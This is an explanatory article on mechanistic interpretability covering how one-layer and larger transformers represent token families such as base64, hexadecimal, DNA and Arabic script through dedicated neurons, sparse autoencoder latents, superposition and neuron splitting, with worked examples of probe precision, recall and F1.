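# How transformers of different sizes represent narrow families of tokens

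## What is a narrow token family, and how can a neuron represent one?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most are transformers, which pass every piece through a stack of similar layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what the parts of these networks compute, have found parts that respond to one narrow kind of text, such as base64 strings, hexadecimal digits, DNA sequences, or Arabic script. These kinds of text are easy to define exactly, often by listing the permitted characters, so they are convenient for studying how the insides of small and large models relate.

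### Tokens, base64 and hexadecimal

Before a language model reads text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) describes as "the units that a model reads and writes". *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) calls byte-pair encoding, or BPE, the de facto standard method for language models. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted BPE from a data-compression algorithm. This version starts with single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The final vocabulary holds the starting characters plus one symbol for each merge. From a toy dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", BPE learns "low" and the word-ending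 "er", so it can split the unseen word "lower" into those two pieces.

Most current tokenizers start from bytes, the 256 values computers use to store text, instead of characters. They encode new text by applying the learned merges in a fixed order, so the same text always gives the same tokens (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025). Because merges follow frequency, common English words become single tokens while rarer strings stay in fragments. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from a small transformer trained at Anthropic. Its tokenizer splits the Arabic letter ث into two tokens, one for each byte, and base64 strings into pieces such as "zf", "mF" and "Gp". Because it has a token for "89", it never produces "8" followed by "9" as separate tokens.

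Base64 encodes arbitrary data as printable characters for systems that accept only plain text. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) sets out the standard. The encoder regroups every three bytes (24 bits) into four blocks of six bits. Each block is a number from 0 to 63, which stands for one character in a fixed alphabet: A to Z, a to z, 0 to 9, + and /, in that order.

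The letters of "Cat" have the byte values 67, 97 and 116, or 01000011 01100001 01110100 in binary. Regrouping these bits into blocks of six gives 010000 110110 000101 110100, or 16, 54, 5 and 52. In the base64 alphabet, these numbers stand for Q, 2, F and 0, so "Cat" becomes Q2F0. Hexadecimal, or base16, works the same way with blocks of four bits and an alphabet of sixteen characters, 0 to 9 and A to F. Each byte yields exactly two characters, so "Cat" becomes 43 61 74.

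The encoded string carries the same information as the original, but its statistics are very different from those of English. Josefsson notes in the security considerations that the encoding leaves a "characteristic probability distribution" that a codebreaker can use, and a language model can use it too. Here, a token family is a set of tokens that belong together by alphabet, script or format. A family is useful to a predictor because its tokens are common in the family's own text and rare elsewhere.

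Bricken and colleagues turned that idea into a score. For a string $s$ and a kind of text $C$, they estimate

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid C)}{P(s)}$$

which is positive when the string is likelier within that kind of text than in the training data as a whole. They model base64 as random draws from its 64 characters and DNA as random draws from A, T, C and G. For Arabic and Hebrew they rely on the blocks of character codes reserved for each script.

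Some families are easier to recognize from a single token than others. Arabic characters hardly occur outside Arabic-script text, but the token "fr" could be part of a base64 string or the common abbreviation for French. "CAT" is both a DNA sequence and an English word, which is why the DNA score always uses two or more tokens together. Families also overlap. Hexadecimal strings pass the base64 test because every hexadecimal character is in the base64 alphabet.

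Recognising a token family helps a model predict the next token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has a loss of $\log_2 V$ bits per token, which is 15.6 bits for 50,000 tokens. Suppose the model recognises that the text is base64 and that the next token has two characters. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 such pairs, and spreading probability evenly over them gives a loss of 12 bits. For hexadecimal there are 256 pairs, and the loss is 8 bits. A model that did not detect the change of format and kept most of its probability on English words would have a loss above 15.6 bits. The data inside a base64 string may be close to random, so the model often cannot predict the exact token, but recognising the family rules out most of the wrong candidates.

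### What a neuron computes

A transformer keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back to it. Attention layers move information between positions, so the vector at one base64 fragment can record that the previous tokens were also base64 fragments. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns those scores into probabilities.

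The neurons sit in the MLP layers. In the account that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, give of a standard transformer, the activation of neuron $i$ comes to

$$a_i = \sigma\big(w_i \cdot \gamma(h) + b_i\big)$$

and the layer then updates the residual stream to

$$h' = h + \sum_i a_i v_i + b_{\text{proj}}.$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, and $\gamma$ rescales it to a standard size. The vector $w_i$ holds the neuron's input weights, which determine the pattern it detects, and $b_i$ is a threshold term. The function $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity. Its simplest form, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The neuron adds the vector $v_i$ to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, and $b_{\text{proj}}$ is a constant.

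A neuron could detect base64 text by combining two inputs. Let $x$ be 1 if the current token looks like a base64 fragment and $y$ be 1 if the preceding tokens did, with each 0 otherwise. With an input weight of 1 on each and a threshold term of −1, the activation is ReLU$(x + y - 1)$, which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The written vector $v_i$ then raises the scores of other base64 fragments. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, reported a real neuron with this behaviour in a one-layer model.

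Single neurons are worth studying because a nonlinearity acts on each one separately, which makes the choice of axes matter. If only linear operations surround a vector, an engineer can rotate it on the way in and undo the rotation on the way out without changing the model's output. The coordinates of such a vector have no special status, and in theory the residual stream is of this type. A nonlinearity such as ReLU removes this freedom. Applying ReLU to the vector (1, −1) gives (1, 0), but rotating the vector 45 degrees counterclockwise, applying ReLU, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. They say it makes it plausible, but does not guarantee, that the model aligns meaningful properties with single neurons.

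Gurnee and colleagues checked this on compound words such as "social security" and found that the best 50 single neurons in a layer detected them better than the best 50 axes of a randomly mixed version of the same activations. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that the residual stream's coordinates also carry special significance, so its contrast with neurons is weaker in practice than in theory. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately.

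### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". The model may represent it with one neuron or with a direction across many neurons. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to only one feature. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, that is active on the keyword "return" only when the surrounding text is Go code. They add that it is hard to prove that such a neuron is monosemantic, since it might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

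A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, the neuron that best tracks base64 text also fires on program code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. Someone who looked only at its response to base64 strings could easily mistake it for one that responds only to base64.

Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons. The hypothesis is that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own overlapping combination of neurons, which works tolerably well as long as few features occur at once. Arabic script in the same one-layer model illustrates how a feature can be spread across neurons. Only one of the layer's 512 neurons had any Arabic text among the twenty examples that activated it most strongly, and only one of its twenty was Arabic. The model still represented Arabic script,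 along a direction to which 27 neurons contributed noticeably. The neuron that followed this direction most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. This example alone doesn't establish superposition, which also requires the layer as a whole to represent more features than it has neurons.

To find such directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary. Let $x$ be the vector of all neuron activations in the layer. The encoder computes

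$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

and the decoder rebuilds the activations as

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length one, a column of the decoder's weight matrix, and $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly that direction is present. $W_e$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are weights and constants that the SAE learns. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_i$, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from their 512-neuron layer. In the dictionary they studied most closely, with 4,096 latents, one latent responds to hexadecimal strings and predicts them.

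The SAE is trained only on activations, so a latent could reflect a pattern in the data that the rest of the model ignores. Two measurements can check for this, and both also work for neurons. One is the logit weights of a neuron or latent, which measure how much it directly raises or lowers each output token's score when it is active. They are computed by multiplying its output direction by the unembedding matrix, with an approximate correction for the final rescaling. For the DNA latent, all the top tokens are combinations of nucleotide letters such as AGT and GCC. In a one-layer model, this direct effect is the only effect. In a deeper model, the neuron also affects the output through later layers, which the logit weights leave out.

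Ablation means setting a neuron or latent to zero and measuring what changes in the model's predictions. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic-script latent on a stretch of Arabic text, the model gave lower probability to the Arabic tokens that followed and higher probability to the full stop, a character that Arabic shares with other scripts.

### What could happen to a base64 neuron in a larger model

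"Larger" here means having more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Much of the evidence on size comes from Pythia, a series of models from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI trained them all on the same data in the same order, so they differ mainly in size. Gurnee and colleagues studied seven of them, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The table lists some of these alongside the one-layer model described above.

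| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer Anthropic model | 1 | 512 | 512 |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 2,048 | 12,288 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 16,384 | 524,288 |

From the smallest Pythia model to the largest in the table, the number of parameters grows about a hundredfold and the number of neurons about forty-threefold. The size of an SAE dictionary is separate from the number of neurons in the model. The largest dictionary for the one-layer model had as many latents as Pythia-1B has neurons, though the one-layer model itself had only 512 neurons.

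Suppose a small model has one base64 neuron. A larger model is a separate network with its own training run, so no neuron carries over, and neurons in the two models have to be compared by their behaviour. A useful tool for this is the k-sparse probe, a simple linear classifier that detects a feature using at most k neurons. Its performance is measured by precision, the share of its detections that are base64, and recall, the share of base64 tokens that it detects. The non-base64 examples should include hexadecimal, web addresses and program code, because if they are all English prose, the probe may use a neuron that responds to anything that is not prose.

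The neuron might persist in the larger model, in which case a probe with k = 1 finds a single neuron there with both high precision and high recall. Its activations should also rise and fall with those of the small model's neuron on the same text, and ablating it should worsen predictions on base64 but have little effect on other text.

A neuron might split into several neurons that each detect part of the family, such as one for digits in base64 and another for letters. Each has high precision but low recall as a detector of base64 in general. A probe that uses more neurons (a larger k) recovers the whole family. A sign of splitting is that usually only one of these neurons is active on any one token. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same pattern for professional athletes, where different neurons respond to different sports.

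If a combination of neurons replaces the single base64 neuron, a probe with k = 1 again does poorly and one with a larger k again does well, so the scores alone cannot distinguish this case from splitting. Unlike in splitting, these neurons fire together on the same base64 token, and each also fires on unrelated text. Gurnee and colleagues found three such polysemantic neurons for "social security". None was reliable alone, but their summed activation separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else they tested. Such neurons tend to have high recall and low precision, but so does a neuron for a broader category, such as encoded data of any sort. Telling the two apart requires checking what else makes the neuron fire.

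Finally, the neuron might disappear without a replacement. Then no probe could detect base64 in any MLP layer, even a probe that uses every neuron. This would be weak evidence that the model had stopped recognising base64, because the information could be elsewhere in the model. Gurnee and colleagues found no small set of neurons for word prefixes and suffixes, probably because these are properties of single tokens, which the model already gets from the vector it looks up for each token at the start. To conclude that the larger model had lost the feature, one would also want to see it predict base64 text no better than a model that could not tell base64 from other strings of mixed letters and digits.

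## How does a one-layer transformer recognise base64 text?

Researchers at Anthropic have looked for representations of base64 text in two one-layer transformers. In the first, they found a neuron that appears to respond only to base64 text. In the second, they found no such neuron, but the model still represented base64 as a direction across many neurons. The most likely cause of the difference is the activation function, the nonlinearity that turns a neuron's input into its activation.

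### A neuron that responds to base64

Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU that comes close to $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the neuron's own input, so a large input to one neuron has no effect on its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which turns a whole list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. They call the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

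$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x * \text{softmax}(x), \qquad \text{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Here $x$ lists the inputs to all the neurons in the layer, and $*$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Because the shares add up to 1, a neuron with a large input takes most of the total and leaves little for the rest. The paper gives three examples for a layer of four neurons:

| Inputs to the neurons | Activations after SoLU |
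|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | about (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | about (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) |

In the first example, the two large inputs suppress the two small ones. In the second, one neuron carries the whole signal and keeps nearly all of it. In the third, four neurons share the signal and each keeps only a quarter.

For example, the vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but SoLU leaves the first almost unchanged and shrinks the second to (½, ½, ½, ½), which has length 1. A feature on a single neuron therefore keeps almost all of its strength, while one spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of it. During training, this favours putting a feature on its own neuron.

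In a one-layer model with this activation function, Elhage and colleagues found a neuron that appears to fire precisely on base64 text, such as the encoded strings in web addresses. Its logit weights fit that description, because when the neuron is active they raise the scores of mixed-case fragments that rarely occur in words and lower those of common English words. The same model has a neuron for text in capitals and another for a number followed by a comma, as in "12,000".

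Because the model has only one layer, the neuron affects the output only through these logit weights. Apart from rescaling by normalisation, it adds $a \cdot w_t$ to the score of token $t$, where $a$ is its activation and $w_t$ is its logit weight for that token. For example, if the activation is 4 and the logit weights are 0.5 for "zf" and −0.25 for "the", the neuron adds 2 to the score of "zf" and subtracts 1 from the score of "the". This raises the score of "zf" by 3 relative to "the", which multiplies its relative probability by about 20 ($e^3 \approx 20$).

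A description of what activates the neuron, together with its logit weights, gives a complete rule from input to output: if the current text is base64, the next token is more likely to be base64 too. We can check the two halves of this rule against each other, because the first comes from text that activates the neuron and the second from the model's weights alone.

However, the evidence for the first half is limited. Elhage and colleagues studied neurons mainly through the passages that activated them most strongly, and they describe this part of their work as exploratory. They report no figures for how much base64 the neuron misses or how often it responds weakly to other text. In a note added after publication, they warn that such passages show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it is strongly active.

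### Base64 without a base64 neuron

Bricken and colleagues used ReLU in their one-layer model. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so unlike SoLU, it doesn't penalise features that are spread over many neurons. They trained the model on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, and then trained SAEs on its 512 neurons.

The base64 latent is labelled A/1/2357. The letter stands for the first of two transformers trained for the study, the middle number for the dictionary of 4,096 latents, and the last number for the latent's entry in that dictionary. This latent was compared with every neuron in the layer, using the Pearson correlation between their activations. A correlation of 1 means the activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and a correlation of 0 means they have no linear relationship.

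The best match was neuron 470, but its correlation with the latent was only 0.18, so it accounts for about 3% of the variation in the latent's activation. As mentioned earlier, this neuron also fires on code, HTML labels and parts of URLs. Its logit weights raise base64 tokens slightly, but they raise other tokens, such as filename endings, much more. Searching this model neuron by neuron would therefore turn up a neuron that helps with base64 but mostly does other things.

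An SAE can produce a latent that looks sensible without tracking anything well defined, so Bricken and colleagues also compared the latent with a computational proxy that needs no neural network. The proxy is the score $\log \big( P(s \mid C) / P(s) \big)$ introduced earlier. They calculated $P(s)$ by multiplying together the overall frequencies of the tokens in the string. They calculated $P(s \mid C)$, the probability of the string as base64, by multiplying together a factor of 1/64 for each character in the base64 alphabet and $10^{-10}$ for each other character. A latent may also respond to earlier tokens, so they took the highest score among the stretches of text that end at the current token.

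Suppose that "zf" makes up one in a million tokens in the training data. Its probability as random base64 is 1/4,096, which is 244 times higher, so its score is about 5.5 (using natural logarithms). Suppose also that "the" makes up one in a thousand tokens. Its probability as random base64 is 1/262,144, which is 262 times lower, so its score is about −5.6.

The correlation between the latent and this proxy is just 0.38, which Bricken and colleagues believe is mainly because the proxy is too broad. By the arithmetic above, any two-character token of letters and digits rarer than one in 4,096 scores above zero, whatever text it comes from. Hexadecimal strings also score high, but the model's dictionary has a separate latent for them, A/1/3817. The latent also tends not to fire on single digits in base64, which are covered by one of the dictionary's two other base64 latents. Because the proxy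 is crude, the low correlation is weak evidence against the latent. When Bricken and colleagues sampled text at different levels of activation, they found the latent quite specific to base64.

The paper's second transformer provides better evidence that the latent is not an accident. It had the same design and training data as the first but started from different random weights. A separate SAE trained on it has a base64 latent whose activations correlate 0.85 with those of A/1/2357. This is higher than the typical correlation, since the median latent in the first dictionary had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the second. For neurons, the median was 0.46.

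Both models learned from the same data, though, so a match between them could reflect patterns in the data that any network would pass along. To test this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the trained model's weights and trained an SAE on the result. Many of this SAE's latents each responded to a single token. The others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broader kinds of text, such as code, and the researchers could not make much sense of them. The base64 latent's logit weights also suggest that the latent reflects the model itself and not just the data, because they favour base64 tokens even though the SAE is not given the model's output.

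### DNA, Arabic and Hebrew in the same model

Bricken and colleagues ran the same comparisons for three more families. They chose all four because each has an exact definition, so the results are weak evidence of how a typical feature behaves.

| Token family | Correlation with the proxy | Correlation with the matching latent in the second model | Nearest neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 | Neuron 470 (correlation 0.18), which also fires on code, HTML and URLs |
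| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 | Neuron 67, for which DNA is a tiny share of the text that activates it |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 | Neuron 489, which fires on a mixture of non-English languages |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 | Neuron 489 again (correlation 0.1) |

The latents' correlations with their proxies vary widely, but the matches between the two models are all close, which suggests that the proxies differ in quality more than the latents do. For example, the DNA proxy excludes "TGG AGT" because of the space, but the latent fires there. The latent also fires on the punctuation before the sequence in "5'-TCT", where it helps the model predict the letters that follow. In a sample of disagreements between the latent and the proxy, nearly all the text on which only the latent fired was DNA in a form that the proxy did not cover.

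The DNA latent often does not activate on the first few tokens of a sequence. This would be expected if it depends on earlier tokens, since a single fragment such as "CAT" may be an ordinary word.

Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would think the latent responds almost exclusively to Arabic script, which is a reason for caution about the SoLU neuron too.

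The three neurons with the largest weights in the Arabic latent's direction all have negative weights, so the direction partly consists of certain neurons being less active than usual. The neuron most correlated with the Arabic latent, neuron 489, is also the one most correlated with the Hebrew latent. Bricken and colleagues point out that sharing neurons between languages makes sense, because a passage is rarely in two languages, so the features seldom interfere. Neuron 489 can indicate that the text is probably not English, but other neurons have to identify which language it is.

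### Loops through the text

When a language model generates text, it adds each new token to its input and runs again, so a latent can help to reactivate itself. Bricken and colleagues found a single base64 latent in their smallest dictionary, which has 512 latents. This latent raises the probability of tokens such as "Qg" and "zA". If the model outputs one of these, the latent fires again at the next step and makes further base64 more likely.

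They compare such loops to finite state automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read or write symbols. The loop runs through the text, and the network has no internal connection from the latent back to itself. Training taught the model to predict existing text, where base64 tokens usually follow other base64 tokens, but did not teach the latents to work together in this way. The loop appears once the model's own predictions become its input.

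Bricken and colleagues tested whether latents can influence the model's output by holding one at a high value while the model generated text. In one test, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, a sequence it would normally continue, and fixed the Arabic latent at the highest value they had observed. In these tests, the generated text matched what each latent responds to.

Scripts whose characters span several tokens need longer loops. The Tamil letter ண is three bytes, hexadecimal E0 AE A3. The tokenizer makes one token from the first two bytes and another from the third. The first token roughly narrows the character to the Tamil block, and the second identifies the letter. To write Tamil, the model alternates between two latents. One fires on the first part of a character and predicts a second part, and the other fires on the second part and predicts the start of a new character.

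Chinese is more complicated because common characters have their own tokens while rarer ones are split. After a complete character or the second part of a split one, the next token can be either a complete character or the first part of a split one. One latent therefore fires on both complete characters and second parts, and another fires on first parts and predicts second parts.

The larger dictionary shows similar arrangements for Arabic and Hebrew. The main Arabic latent typically fires only on the last token of a split character, and another latent fires on the first. For Hebrew, a second latent fires on the byte D7, which begins most Hebrew characters, and predicts the bytes that can complete them. This may partly explain why the main Hebrew latent correlates only modestly with the proxy. In these scripts, the model has to track both the script and its position within a character. Base64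 is simpler in this respect because each character is a single byte.

### How much depends on the activation function?

Both models represent base64, but only the SoLU model has a neuron dedicated to it. The two models also differ in their training data, so this is not a controlled comparison. Elhage and colleagues trained ordinary versions of their SoLU models for comparison, and at most sizes human raters found more neurons easy to interpret in the SoLU versions. The researchers also say informally that they could not find most neurons of this kind before they used SoLU.

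A more recent experiment isolates the activation function better. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on simple children's stories, all with the same random seed and data order. Each MLP layer in their main model has 8,192 neurons. After ReLU, a function called TopK keeps the 8 largest activations and sets the rest to zero. *TopK Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach, replacing the final activation function of selected transformer layers with TopK.

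To measure how interpretable the neurons were, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe each of 100 neurons from the text that activated it most. Using only that description, the language model then had to distinguish ten other passages that activated the neuron from ten that did not. It was right 86.6% of the time for the TopK model and 66.7% for a model of the same width without TopK, where guessing would give 50%. The extra neurons alone do not explain the TopK model's score.

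They also trained a layer of 1,024 ordinary ReLU neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each sparse neuron's role ended up concentrated in about 20 ordinary neurons, and each ordinary neuron took on parts of the roles of about 150 sparse ones. Base64 looks similar in Bricken and colleagues' ReLU model, where one feature is spread over many neurons that also serve other features. The experiment used children's stories, which contain little base64, so it does not test base64 directly.

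Making activations sparse does not guarantee dedicated neurons either. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time and found that the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a small example. In a version adapted to token families, base64, DNA, Arabic and Hebrew are equally common, each has its own next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off.

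If the neuron fires only on base64, the model predicts the next token perfectly a quarter of the time. Otherwise it must guess among three tokens, so its average loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires on both base64 and DNA, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The shared neuron gives better predictions, even though the model has no superposition.

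This argument depends on neurons being scarce, which may be why the very wide layers of Korznikov and colleagues did better. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that small artificial networks were more monosemantic with more neurons per layer. Negative threshold terms, which stop a neuron from responding to weak inputs, had a similar effect. The activation function is one of several things that affect whether a family gets its own neuron.

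The main objection to the SoLU result concerns the LayerNorm that Elhage and colleagues added after SoLU. With SoLU alone, a model performed only as well as an ordinary model 30% to 50% smaller, and adding LayerNorm recovered the loss. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. Its output stays the same if all its inputs are multiplied by the same positive number, so it can undo much of the suppression that SoLU applies.

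Take a pattern spread over two of four neurons, with inputs (1, 1, 0, 0). SoLU reduces it to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), which would look negligible to someone inspecting the neurons. LayerNorm then turns it into (1, 1, −1, −1). The much stronger input (4, 4, 0, 0) gives exactly the same final result. In general, the denominator of the softmax cancels out:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x * e^{x})$$

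Competition between neurons still shapes the pre-LayerNorm activations that researchers look at, but the shared denominator does not affect what the model does. Elhage and colleagues suggest that their models have two tiers of features. Some have their own neurons and dominate whenever they are present. Others are spread across many neurons as small activations, which LayerNorm enlarges when no dedicated neuron is strongly active.

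One of the researchers tested this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this pattern. After LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The test was informal and he knew which examples were which, but he thought the difference was too large for bias to explain. The drop in performance without LayerNorm also suggests that the hidden features contribute to the model's performance.

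The paper gives no such count for the base64 neuron. The rule "base64 now, so base64 next" probably holds when that neuron is strongly active, but its weak activations may also help represent something else. Other token families could be represented only in those weak activations, and a search for dedicated neurons in the SoLU model would then miss them.

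## What happens to these neurons as the model grows?

The one-layer SoLU model with the base64 neuron was the smallest in a series trained by Elhage and colleagues. Each model was roughly four times the size of the one before, and the largest had 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. While exploring these models, they noticed that some narrow neurons in small models seemed to be replaced by several even narrower ones in larger models.

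### Neuron splitting

Elhage and colleagues call this pattern neuron splitting. For example, a small model has one neuron for hexadecimal text, while a larger model has neurons for particular hexadecimal characters, such as "3". A small model also has one neuron for tokens in German text that also occur in English, while a larger model has neurons for particular tokens of this kind, such as "die".

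The researchers found three separate neurons for "die" in the early layers of their larger models, one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. None of them fires on the English word. Other neurons respond to "<" in Python code, in chat logs, or in HTML. Many early neurons follow this pattern, which the researchers describe as "token X in language Y". The small model's German neuron responds to many German tokens, while each "die" neuron in the larger models responds to one token in one language.

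The evidence for splitting is thin. Elhage and colleagues mention "several cases" but say they did not investigate them in detail. They do not report which model sizes they compared, how many neurons replaced the hexadecimal neuron, or whether a general hexadecimal neuron remained alongside the new ones. If one did remain, the larger model gained neurons without splitting the original. They also relied on the strongest activations, so a neuron that fires on every hexadecimal character, but most strongly on "3", could look like a neuron for "3" alone.

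No later study appears to have traced a base64 or hexadecimal neuron across model sizes, so the rest of the evidence is about other features.

### Probing the same features in seven models

Gurnee and colleagues tested more systematically how the number of neurons that represent a feature changes with model size. They used k-sparse probes on the seven Pythia models described earlier to study more than 100 features, including natural languages, programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people. None of the features is base64 or hexadecimal. The closest are simple text properties, such as whether a token is all digits or all capitals, or contains characters outside the basic English set. They also probed for nine European languages, of which only Greek has its own script.

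For each feature, model and layer, the researchers recorded the neurons' activations on labelled text. They kept the 1,024 neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the feature. They then trained a linear classifier, discarded the neurons with the smallest weights and retrained it, and repeated this to go from 256 neurons down to one. They tested each classifier on new examples and reported the score from the best layer.

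The score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and close to 0 if either precision or recall is close to 0. In a comparison of ways to choose the neurons, the best single neuron scored about 0.83 on average, and a good set of eight scored about 0.9. Neurons chosen at random still scored 0.57 for one neuron and 0.76 for eight, so a middling score is weak evidence that a neuron represents a feature.

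On average, representations became sparser as models grew, so larger models needed fewer neurons to reach a given score, but features differed widely. For facts about people, such as whether someone is an athlete, the small models had no good single neuron, but the larger models often did. The same was true of some languages and programming languages. Parts of speech and compound words needed about the same number of neurons at every size. For other features, the best single neuron's score varied from one size to the next without a clear trend.

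The smallest models, however, represented some of the simplest text properties most sparsely. Gurnee and colleagues think this is due to splitting. For example, a small model might have one neuron for all text in capitals, while a larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code, and people shouting on the internet, making a general one unnecessary. A probe for capitals would then need several neurons in the larger model to match the score that one neuron achieved in the small model. This is their interpretation of the scores, and they do not identify the general neuron in a small model or the neurons that replaced it in a larger one.

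Their method could also hide splitting in the language features. For natural and programming languages, they averaged each neuron's activation over a whole passage before training the probe. For example, a model might have a neuron for "3" in hexadecimal text. A passage of 100 random hexadecimal characters has a $(15/16)^{100}$ chance, or about 0.2%, of containing no "3". The neuron's average activation would therefore be above zero for almost every such passage, and a probe could score close to 1 using this neuron alone.

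For simple text properties, the probes worked on single tokens, where a split does lower the score. This may partly explain why splitting seems to affect capitals but not languages. Gurnee and colleagues knew about the problem and checked some of the language neurons token by token. These neurons, including a French one in the smallest model, did seem to fire throughout text in their language.

Larger models also give the probe more neurons to choose from. Even if all the models organised their features in the same way, the best of the half a million neurons in Pythia-6.9B would probably be a better detector than the best of the twelve thousand in Pythia-70M. Gurnee and colleagues compare their probes with ones that use the same number of random mixtures of neurons, but this baseline does not correct for the difference because it does not pick the best mixtures from a large pool. Some of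 the average rise in sparsity could therefore come from selection. The fall in sparsity for simple text properties is harder to explain by selection, which would raise their scores.

### What a split looks like to a probe

Suppose, as an idealised example, that each of the 16 hexadecimal characters is a separate token and that all are equally common. A small model has one neuron that fires on all of them and on nothing else, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 1. In a larger model, this neuron has split cleanly into 16, one for each character. Measured against the whole family, each new neuron still has a precision of 1, but its recall is only 1/16 and its F1 is about 0.12.

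The neuron for "3" never fires on anything but hexadecimal, so its precision is 1. But it detects only one hexadecimal token in 16, so its recall is 1/16 and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times \frac{1}{16}}{1 + \frac{1}{16}} = \frac{2}{17} \approx 0.12.$$

A probe that uses k of the 16 neurons has a recall of k/16 and an F1 of 2k/(16 + k):

| Neurons in the probe | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
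| 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The larger model represents hexadecimal in more detail than the small one, but someone who looked only at its best single neuron would think the model had almost lost the feature. If a fifth of the test tokens were hexadecimal, a probe that labelled every token as hexadecimal would have a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1, and an F1 of 0.33. This useless probe would have a higher F1 than the "3" neuron, which never makes a false detection, so it helps to look at precision and recall separately.

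Superposition can produce a similar pattern of scores. Suppose the test set has 1,600 hexadecimal tokens and 6,400 others, and the larger model has three polysemantic neurons that all fire on every hexadecimal token. Each neuron also fires on 1,600 of the other tokens, with no overlap between the three groups. A probe can then identify the hexadecimal tokens perfectly by requiring at least two of the neurons to fire.

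| | Clean split | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons involved | 16 | 3 |
| Precision of one neuron | 1 | 0.5 |
| Recall of one neuron | 0.06 | 1 |
| F1 of one neuron | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| F1 of all the neurons together | 1 | 1 |
| Neurons active on a hexadecimal token | 1 | 3 |
| Neurons active on any other token | 0 | 0 or 1 |

Both cases reach an F1 of 1 with all the neurons together, but the number of neurons active at once, or co-activation, separates them.

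Tokenizers complicate this test. Many hexadecimal tokens have two characters, and "3f" would activate both the "3" neuron and the "f" neuron. Of the 256 possible pairs, 240 consist of two different characters, so most two-character tokens would activate two neurons even after a clean split. One would have to check that the "3" neuron does not activate on tokens without a "3".

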